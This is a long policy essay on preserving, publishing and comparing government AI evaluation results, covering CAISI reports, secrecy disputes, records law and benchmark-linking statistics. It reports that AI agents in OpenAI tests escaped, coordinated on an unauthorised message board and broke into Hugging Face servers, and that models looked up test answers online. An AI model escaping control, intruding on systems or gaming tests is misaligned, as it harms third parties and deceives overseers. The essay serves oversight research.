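| SP 2400-801 | CAISSI | How much AI helps people do a task | Draft in November 2026, comments open until 22 February 2027 |

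AI 800-1 was the most ambitious of the four. Its second draft set out seven objectives for developers, from identifying how people might misuse a model to disclosing how the company manages the risk, and included long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber dangers. Consultation opened on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the document's legal foundations. However, the draft also relied on the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force, and comments closed on 15 March as planned. After that the work seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows no further step by December 2025.

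The office then turned to narrower, more technical subjects. AI 800-2 covers benchmarks, which work best when tasks are structured, easy to check and stable over time (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses statistical models that can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the AI system. NIST demonstrates the technique on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks, and finds that it often estimates uncertainty more precisely. A new administration has little reason to object to either document, which may be why this work went ahead. But neither replaces the advice in AI 800-1 on what a developer should do about a dangerous model.

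The office did return to one subject from AI 800-1, uplift studies. An appendix to the 2025 draft lists them among the ways of measuring danger and gives the example of people who use an AI system to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the model, then compare their success. On 24 November 2026 the office released a draft devoted to the subject, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The topic had by then survived two changes of name and the loss of the executive order behind its first appearance.

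Uplift studies especially need a written method because human participants add so much variation. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026). The remedies they document include standard libraries of tasks and numbered versions of the testing software, which would let a later team give new participants the same work under the same conditions. Published studies often leave out important details for safety reasons, so other teams can't repeat them.

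SP 2400-801 is an initial draft on a narrower subject than AI 800-1, but its new number could lead future readers to mistake it for a later edition. NIST was still using the old numbering style in August 2026, when it invited comments on a draft called AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026), so the change probably followed Trump's September order on vocabulary.

NIST has applied the new vocabulary unevenly. Its long-standing web page on artificial intelligence, last modified the day after the order, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses the new terms to announce a November report from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. The group that will continue some of the work is still called the NIST AI Consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST could avoid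 most of the confusion by publishing a single table of old and new names and numbers, including drafts that never became final.

### Europe's late standards

A company that follows a technical standard listed by the European Commission in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping and accuracy, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to skip the final vote on any draft that had passed an earlier one, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

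A month later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. A fair argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what the requirements meant in practice. But any test results that the law would have produced during the delay may never exist.

The duties for frontier models started on time because developers can rely on the code of practice until a suitable standard is available. Experts and officials wrote the code in under a year. As the International Network notes, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. Other governments could copy this approach by setting the date of a testing duty in law, starting with a code that experts can revise, and adding the standard when it is ready.

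### Keeping the knowledge when people leave

Overlapping appointments let a new person work alongside their predecessor. In an office of about 30 people, a three-month overlap in one post uses less than 1% of a year's staff time. This suits planned departures, but it can't help when a director is gone after four days. Overlap is more useful at lower levels, between the people who run each test, and it should start before anyone has announced that they are leaving.

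A civil servant in a permanent career post is harder to dismiss than a political appointee, though this protection has weakened in the United States. In January 2025 Trump ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes it easier to remove career officials who influence policy. Permanent posts also don't stop people from resigning. Bolton and his co-authors found the rise in departures among career officials, and AI testers can earn far more in industry than most of the people in their data. Career status is still worth having for a few senior technical posts, ideally with higher pay.

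Secondments bring in people who have used the newest models, but those people leave when their terms end. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme for technologists on temporary appointments, hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year. A testing office that took a group of them at once would also lose them at once, unless it staggered their start dates. Developers' employees would have an obvious conflict of interest if they tested their own company's models, so exchanges between governments look safer. Transformer notes that the US and British offices already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing. If each office sent a tester to the other for a year, both governments would have someone who knew the other's methods, at least for unclassified work.

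Of the four, logs of failed methods probably give the most benefit for the effort. The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. Software can save most of this automatically. But a raw log won't help a newcomer who doesn't know what to look for, and a single run on Zero Energy can use more than 70 million tokens. Someone has to write a plain-language page on what the team tried, on which model, what went wrong, and when it might be worth trying again, since a technique that fails on one model may work on its successor. The notes would also interest attackers, so an office would have to restrict who can read the most sensitive ones.

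Testers get little credit for writing up failures, and a busy team will put it off. An office could require the write-up before it closes a project. Once a year, it could also give the file for an old test to someone who never worked on it and ask them to rerun the test. Every question that person has to ask a colleague reveals something missing from the file, and the office can add it while the colleague still works there.

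## Records, publication and secrecy

It is safer to check each test's file against a fixed list on the day the project closes than to wait for a yearly rerun of the test to expose gaps. By then, the colleague who could fill them may have left.

### What a reusable record contains

| What to keep | What a later team can work out from it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Whether two scores belong to the same system |
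| The tasks and their version number | Whether a newer model took the same test |
| Elicitation, including prompts and number of attempts | How hard the testers tried |
| Tools and internet access | What the model could do besides answer |
| Compute budget | Whether a failed run showed a lack of ability or just ran out of tokens |
| Raw transcripts | Whether the model did the task or found a way round it |
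| Scoring rules | Whether partial success counted |
| Uncertainty | Whether chance could explain a difference |
| Known faults | Whether an error made the test easier or harder |

Losing one of these can be enough to spoil a result. CAISI (2026), the US office under its second name, gave the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Suppose that in 2028 a new team finds only that figure and another evaluator's 80% for a later model. The team can't tell whether models improved or the second evaluator's setup produced higher scores. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the token budget. The team could make a fair comparison by running the later model under CAISI's conditions, but only if it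 knew all three.

CAISI's report gives the budget as 500,000 "weighted" tokens. But the definition of a weighted token is in an appendix to a different report, from seven months earlier, so a successor needs both documents.

In the same report, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini each score 32% on a hacking benchmark. The DeepSeek figure is an estimate from a subset of the tasks, according to a note. Anyone reading a copy of the table without the note would take that figure for a full measurement.

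Raw transcripts are the largest item on the list and probably the one an office is most tempted to delete. But they can change what a score means, because scoring software marks a correct answer the same way wherever the model got it. When NIST staff reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, they found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which o3 had.

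Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete transcripts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which is at most 300 megabytes of text at about four bytes per token. All twelve runs would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### The June instruction and the reports around it

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the US office to stop publishing model assessments, according to Hindustan Times. As a civilian agency, the office had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

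Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the office's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. Hindustan Times attributes the removal to an instruction from the White House. A 4 June copy of NIST's list of the office's news doesn't include the announcement. The text survived because a press-release service had carried it and several news outlets had reported it. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended, but a future official who relied on the government's website might not learn that they had existed.

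The office's published model assessments make a short list.

| Published | Model assessed | Testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | US and UK |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | US and UK |
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | US |
| After tests in November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | US |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US |
| *June 2026* | *Instruction to stop publishing* | |
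| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | US |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | US and UK |

The five reports published by May 2026 covered seven models, or fewer than one in five of the 40-odd assessments the office had completed by then. Every report since 2024 has been about a Chinese model, with American models appearing only for comparison. The office had therefore stopped publishing reports about American models about a year and a half before it was ordered to end the series.

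The two July reports are hard to reconcile with the June instruction. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the office had suddenly stopped publishing its assessments, and that the office was still not publishing in November. The Kimi K3 assessment, last updated on 12 August, seems to be the latest. Nobody has published the wording of the instruction, so the instruction may have exempted Chinese models, or somebody may have allowed the two reports as exceptions.

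An exemption for Chinese models would make political sense. When the first DeepSeek report came out, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying it showed that "American AI dominates". If officials release only the results they like, the published reports can mislead as a set even when each one is accurate.

The July reports also gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Z.ai had published no hacking results of its own for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's assessment filled a gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the British cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code. The assessment refers readers to earlier published reports for details of how it combined scores. If officials had removed those reports, as they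 removed the May announcement, the new figures would have been much harder to interpret.

Publications on method continued through the autumn, including the office's draft on uplift studies in November. In October, its industry partner Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it and the best got about 67% right. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. A company could therefore publish results on American models under a government partnership while the office itself published none.

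### The framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House was due to discuss the framework with companies the next day. CBS News reported in September that neither the companies nor the government has to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

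On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

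*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first response, which came quickly and consisted of 132 pages from the White House science office, almost entirely blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in the case in September, but on 30 October the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

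The October refusal came with an index that describes each withheld document without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the index shows:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, from 24 May, is the only record the government cites on the legal authority for the framework.
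- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages sent to AI companies between June and September, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

Outsiders learned even from a complete refusal that the framework is short and that officials were approving early users by name. They still don't know what developers are expected to do under it.

The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. But a White House official had said of it in August, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The two positions may be compatible, because agencies can classify a document after someone has requested it, under stricter conditions than usual. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question as of early November.

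### What secrecy protects

Secrecy makes most sense for the test questions, because publishing them would ruin the test for the next model. A developer might deliberately train a model to pass or fail them, but that isn't the only risk. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without being better at the subject.

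Transcripts of successful attacks can be dangerous to publish, because a prompt that got past a model's refusals may work on the public version, and a good answer to a question about a pathogen is dangerous whoever reads it. Companies also need some assurance of confidentiality before they lend an unreleased model. The government says it drew up the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable ground for withholding names. Publishing the names could also help hackers looking for a copy of the model by showing them who has early access.

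These arguments are much weaker for the framework's procedures. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of participants and the criteria for early access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. Apart from the names, it is hard to see how an attacker could use this information. The government has already shared the framework with selected companies, so secrecy mainly keeps it from everybody else, including Congress and the outside evaluators who might notice a mistake.

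Protect Democracy also argues that delay can amount to refusal, because new models arrive every few weeks and information about a review may be out of date before a court orders its disclosure. That is true for someone who wants to influence the next model release, but a three-year-old review is still valuable to a future testing team if somebody kept it.

MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators were worried in August that customers who couldn't understand a "black-box" process for restricting American models would choose Chinese ones.

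Outsiders also need enough detail to check findings that governments rely on. CAISI concluded in May that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index, from Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed fairly steady. CAISI's figure may be the better one because some of its tests were non-public, including one it had built itself, and developers find such tests harder to train for. But outsiders can't rerun those tests to check the figure.

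The response to a July 2026 incident suggests that a detailed account can be published quickly. During internal tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts the same day. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could do this analysis only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and shared them.

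### Destroyed evidence and closed evidence

If an office deletes its test transcripts, its only remedy is to run the test again, which requires the same model and someone who remembers how to do it.

Evidence that an office keeps but doesn't publish can still be useful for most purposes. Outsiders can't check the UK institute's unpublished early results, but its staff can use all of them, and a later government could publish them.

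A result that even the next team of testers can't see is much closer to a destroyed one. This could happen in the United States without anyone intending it. When the security agencies took over the cyber tests, they had no automatic right to results that a developer had given the US office in confidence. The office's staff, in turn, can't read the agencies' classified results without a clearance and a reason to see them. Each team might therefore repeat the other's tests, or make a mistake that the other had already found.

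If the new team finds no result for a model, it may wrongly assume that nobody tested it. An inexpensive remedy, suggested by the index in the Protect Democracy case, is for the testing office to keep a register of every evaluation. Each entry would give the model, date, subject and holder of the file, but none of the findings. All government testers could read the register, and the office could publish a version that omits unreleased models. A successor could then see which tests had been done and whom to ask for the files.

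### Tiered release and delayed declassification

With tiered release, officials divide a file into parts for different readers instead of publishing all or none of it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) did this in November with a joint report on Chinese AI models. The findings, recommendations and two annexes are public, and the table of contents lists a classified annex, so readers know it exists. The five senators had asked the White House for a reply in the same form.

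The public part of a frontier test's record could give the model, the date, the score with its uncertainty, the token budget and the known faults. Approved testers in other agencies and allied governments could see the tasks and most transcripts. The classified part would hold the attack methods that worked and any comparison with secret intelligence. DualChem already works roughly like this. Scale has published a description and overall results but holds back data so that models can't train on it.

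A public summary helps attackers a little. Four days before the deadline for Kimi K3's open release, the Kimi K3 assessment publicly reported that the model's safeguards allowed work on attack code. But anyone with access to the model could have discovered this in an afternoon, while a company deciding whether to install it might never have checked. The balance between helping attackers and informing users is different for an unreleased model, and the summary can wait until release.

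Some information that must stay secret today will be harmless later. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, an American official who classifies a document sets a date or event for declassifying it, normally within ten years and at most 25, with a few longer exceptions. Those periods are far too long for most results about hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by June anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI found had similar hacking ability. Keeping Opus 4.6's overall hacking score secret until 2036 would protect very little.

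An event would work better than a date for ending secrecy. An office could release a model's test results once an open-weight model has matched them, and the test's tasks once the office has stopped using the test. Biological results need more caution, because a dangerous laboratory method doesn't become safe when a newer model appears. The classification order allows longer secrecy for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

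### What the law requires people to keep

The Federal Records Act covers the US office's files, whatever the office is called. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and an official who wilfully and unlawfully destroys records can go to prison. Federal rules also require agencies to document important decisions that officials make orally. If somebody in the White House informally asked the office to drop a series of tests, the staff should therefore record the request.

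The act has gaps that matter for AI tests. Schedules usually let agencies discard working material once they have finished a report, and an official could easily put raw transcripts in that category. The duty also covers only federal records, so if testers use a model through accounts on the developer's machines and the logs stay there, the company may be free to delete them. The act also doesn't guarantee that a new team will be able to run the old testing software.

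The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep documents on high-risk systems for ten years. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical file up to date, which on its own might allow them to overwrite old results. However, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who has to keep a copy of the file for ten years after the model's release. Unless an American company serves Europe through an EU-based developer, some of the evidence about its models should therefore be held in Europe, where a change of US president would not affect it.

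Signatories to the code of practice also promise to keep their safety documentation, including evaluation results, for at least ten years after release. Their reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help a reader understand a test but are a weak check on it. If a model cheated in three of 40 transcripts, five random transcripts would include at least one of the three only about a third of the time.

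In California, a developer may redact parts of the documents that SB 53 makes it publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule is sensible, but it preserves the summary of a risk assessment more reliably than the data behind it.

New York came closest to requiring developers to keep test records designed for reuse. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The amendments that brought the law close to California's seem to have removed this requirement. Restoring it would cost developers little, since storage is cheap and a careful company already keeps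 most of the material.

### The Office of Technology Assessment and its archive

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an earlier American body, shows how much of an office's work can survive its closure. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to give its members technical advice that didn't come from the White House. Republicans cut off its funding after winning both chambers in 1994, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so the office still exists in law, without staff or a budget.

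OTA had published about 750 studies, which survived well. The Government Printing Office issued the collection on CD-ROM. Princeton University put it online, the Federation of American Scientists later opened its own archive, and the University of North Texas preserved the office's website in its "CyberCemetery" of defunct government sites. American government works are generally free of copyright, so none of these institutions had to seek permission.

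People kept using OTA's studies after it closed in 1995. In 1993, OTA had estimated that an attacker who released 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. The study gave separate figures for a sunny day, an overcast day and a calm night. A group of American doctors and public health experts cited the range when they published advice on anthrax in 1999. They could use it because the study included its assumptions along with the result.

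The archives preserved what the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had published, but Congress lost OTA's staff, their contacts and their routine of assembling outside experts for each new question. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 but didn't set up a larger team for them until 2019. That team could read everything OTA had published, but it had to develop its own working methods and relationships with experts.

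An archive of the US testing office's published assessments would preserve less than the archive of Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reports did. An OTA study is mostly argument and estimates, so a reader can follow it decades later without other material. A model's score depends on the model, the test software and the tasks, none of which are in the report. Someone would also have to archive the test itself, with limits on access to the dangerous parts, while the people who can explain it still work at the office.

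OTA's studies were already public when Congress closed the office, and libraries held copies. Most of the US testing office's 40-odd early assessments have never been published, so if that office closed, no university could put them online.

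## Comparing results when the tests are replaced

Even a test archived with its tasks and software eventually stops being useful for new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) tend to reach this point within one to three years. A testing office then needs a new test, and the value of its old results depends on how well it can connect the two tests.

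### Why tests wear out

Mathematics results from CAISI, the US office, show how quickly models can reach a test's ceiling. In December 2025, CAISI reported scores of 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Seven months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported scores between 97% and 100% for all five models. When scores are this close to the maximum, small chance differences decide the ranking. On a similar test from the Stanford Math Tournament, Claude Mythos Preview came last of the five, although it had the best score on both software tests.

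Tasks also leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which included two non-public tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Leaks may not fully explain the difference, since developers can also choose to report the tests on which their models do well.

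Hiding the questions helps, and in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that runs models on unseen data in a sealed environment. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists its first tasks as quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks don't measure dangerous abilities, but the same arrangement would suit tests that do, although models could still reach the maximum score.

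The dangers that tests need to measure also change. In 2025 the US office measured models' hacking ability with the benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench. In July 2026 it added ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. A government worried about attacks on widely used software will learn more from ExploitBench than from another set of hacking puzzles.

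Replacing a test can cause a break in the series of results, and readers can easily mistake that break for a real change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of AI services has fallen after adjusting for improvements in the models. The first version of the index showed prices falling by about 52% a year up to August 2026. But August was the only month when Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived copies, and 286 of July's 295 listings dropped out of the data that month. The 203 models with prices in both months showed a median change of zero. When Zhu ended the series in July, the annual fall shrank to about 40%.

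### One scale for models and tasks

Linking begins with a model of how ability and difficulty produce a score. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests of people:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *θ*))

Here *θ* is the AI model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% of the time when it is two units above. Testers record which model solved which task, then compute the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. The US office uses this method to combine its benchmarks into one score per model.

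The formula depends only on the difference between ability (*θ*) and difficulty (*b*). If you add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, each predicted probability stays the same, so the data can't determine where zero is. Whoever fits the scale has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average task difficulty to zero.

Suppose an office does this for its old test and again, separately, for a harder new one. The average new task also gets a difficulty of zero, so the same AI model receives a lower number on the new scale. If both tests measure the same ability, the gap is the same for every model:

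*θ*(old) = *θ*(new) + *s*

Linking has to estimate the unknown shift *s*. On some scales, tasks can also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The new scale may then be stretched as well as shifted, and the office needs anchors of different abilities to estimate both.

An anchor model takes both tests, and the difference between its two ability scores is an estimate of the shift *s*. This requires the developer to keep the model available. An anchor task appears in both tests, and the difference between its two difficulties also estimates this shift. The office keeps the anchor tasks, but they may leak. If newer models have seen them, they look too easy next to the fresh tasks, and using them to link the tests makes the newer models seem more capable than they are.

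An office might not have to keep many old tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports predicting the models' performance from 1–3% of the questions. A small, secret set of old tasks could therefore make a useful anchor, though one leaked question would do more damage in a small set than in a large one.

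In a bridge study, the office runs the old and new tests side by side on the same models for a planned period. This produces anchors while the models are still in service and the people who know the old test still work at the office.

### Three anchors and a new model

Take three invented anchor models that have taken both tests.

| Anchor | Ability on the old scale | Ability on the new scale | Shift |
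| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The mean shift is 1.57, so a new model that scores 1.2 on the new scale would score about 2.77 on the old one. The three shifts have a standard deviation of 0.31, and dividing this by √3 gives a standard error of 0.18.

With only three anchors, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so a 95% interval multiplies it by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. This gives about ±0.76, so the new model could be anywhere from 2.01 to 3.53 on the old scale. On an old task of difficulty 2.77, its estimated success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Including the uncertainty in the new model's own score would widen the interval further.

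A government that had set a danger threshold at 2.5 on the old scale couldn't be confident that this model exceeded it. With ten anchors and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about ±0.22 and lie entirely above the threshold. It would shrink partly because averaging over more anchors reduces the error and partly because the multiplier falls to 2.26.

On the US office's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so one Rasch unit is about 174 points and an error of ±0.76 is about ±132 points. That interval is about as wide as the gap between GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260 in May 2026, and Opus 4.6, which scored 999.

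Every later transition adds another linking error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error grows with the square root of the number of transitions. It rises from 0.18 after one transition to 0.35 after four and 0.53 after nine. This precision is tolerable for an office that wants to know whether models are improving quickly, but poor for one that has to apply an old threshold.

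It is optimistic to assume that the errors in each link are independent. If the same leaked tasks anchor every link, the errors all go in the same direction and add up, so four links that each overstate the shift by 0.18 overstate it by 0.72 in total. An office that introduces a test should therefore also run it on a few much older models, which gives a direct link that bypasses the intermediate tests.

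### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put many AI tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which adds a slope to the Rasch formula. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The method uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark rather than its result on each question, because many benchmarks publish only the average.

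Ho and colleagues fitted a common scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fewer than one in five possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so the links between benchmarks depend on models tested on several of them. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

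According to Epoch AI, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and has a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fixing these two scores determines the scale's zero point and the size of its units. Epoch AI explains that the two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. This lack of uncertainty is a convention and doesn't mean the two models were measured perfectly.

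The index passes several checks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for about 81% of the variation in actual scores. It also broadly agrees with METR's separate estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compiles 923,158 results from 30 benchmarks and derives capability scores from them. Its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's, though the two collections share some benchmarks, so the check isn't fully independent.

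Where the predictions fail, models seem to have different strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single number can't show these differences, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly for hacking or biology could therefore get an unremarkable score, so the index is a poor way to detect the dangers that governments test for.

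Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model fails a test, the scores give little indication of whether it is slightly or far too hard for them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The estimate should improve as stronger models arrive, but an office that wants to set a threshold on a new test can't wait for them.

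Ho and colleagues also checked whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

People who use the index need to record which edition they used, because Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed points. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the index to compare the models tested in 12,668 academic papers with the best ones available at the time, and finds a median gap of 10.45 points. If Epoch moved its fixed points, 10.45 points would mean something different on the new scale, and readers would need to know how to convert the figure.

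Two indices can also use the same method but have different scales. Anthropic adapted Epoch's software for internal use and added many private benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the group. Few models have results on both the private and the public tests, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

### What the price index shows about doubtful anchors

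Zhu's price index needs a measure of quality, so it too depends on a capability scale. The scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, but only about 8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Each had to have at least ten scores from models on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separate the later models from one another. Zhu fitted these ten benchmarks first, then held their difficulties fixed while placing everything else on the scale.

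This makes the link explicit, so it can be checked. Zhu couldn't run the best test for leaks, which compares models released before and after an anchor's publication, because seven of the ten anchors were older than nearly all the models. A weaker test, for whether anchors worked differently for models from different years, could be run on nine anchors and flagged six. Leaks would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between generations of models. Developers had reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of scores on the other benchmarks.

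Zhu then refitted the scale without the six flagged anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But when Zhu took each model's estimated capability at face value, the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from about 59% to about 32%. Under the more cautious method Zhu chose in advance, it shrank from 40% to 29%, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

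The models stayed in the same order because removing the anchors mainly changed the distances between them. Models scoring 1, 2 and 3 have the same order as models scoring 1, 1.2 and 3, but the second model's lead over the first is 1 in one case and 0.2 in the other. For governments, doubtful anchors may therefore still support a claim that one model is better at hacking than another, but they give much weaker support to a claim that hacking ability has doubled or that a model has crossed a fixed threshold. A claim that one country is some months behind another is more reliable than those last two, because it depends mainly on which older model the new one matches.

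The older models in Zhu's scale tend to have the least certain scores, because companies and leaderboards run more tests on frontier models. A testing office would have the same problem if it had run only a few of its tests on the models it needed as anchors.

### How America's school tests change

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969, and its managers learned from experience that changing a test can make its results hard to compare with earlier ones. In 1986 the average reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have fallen implausibly far since 1984. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated the drop and published their findings in 1990. Many of the questions were the same, but the testers had changed the booklets, including what came before the reading questions, and the time pupils had. In 1988 NAEP gave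 the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable random groups, and the results suggested that the new procedures had caused much of the drop.

NAEP has planned its later changes more carefully. When it revised its long-term trend tests in 2004, it gave the old version to one random group and the revised version to another. When it moved its main reading and mathematics tests for younger pupils from paper to tablets in 2017, some pupils still took them on paper. Because NAEP assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have had nearly equal ability, and NAEP could adjust the tablet scale to match the paper one.

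John White, then Louisiana's head of education, worried that pupils with little experience of computers would do worse on tablets and that a national adjustment would hide this. He was in effect questioning the assumption that the shift was the same for everyone, which AI testers also have to make.

A bridge study is easier with AI models than with pupils in one respect, because a model can take each test from a fresh start and so serve as its own comparison. A pupil who sits both versions may be tired or have learned something from the first, which is why NAEP uses separate groups. But NAEP tests many thousands of pupils, while a testing office has a few dozen models, several of them close relatives from the same company. The office shouldn't count three versions of Claude, for example, as three fully independent anchors. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon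 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard statistical tools come from human testing, whereas AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters.

### Can the US office's reports be compared?

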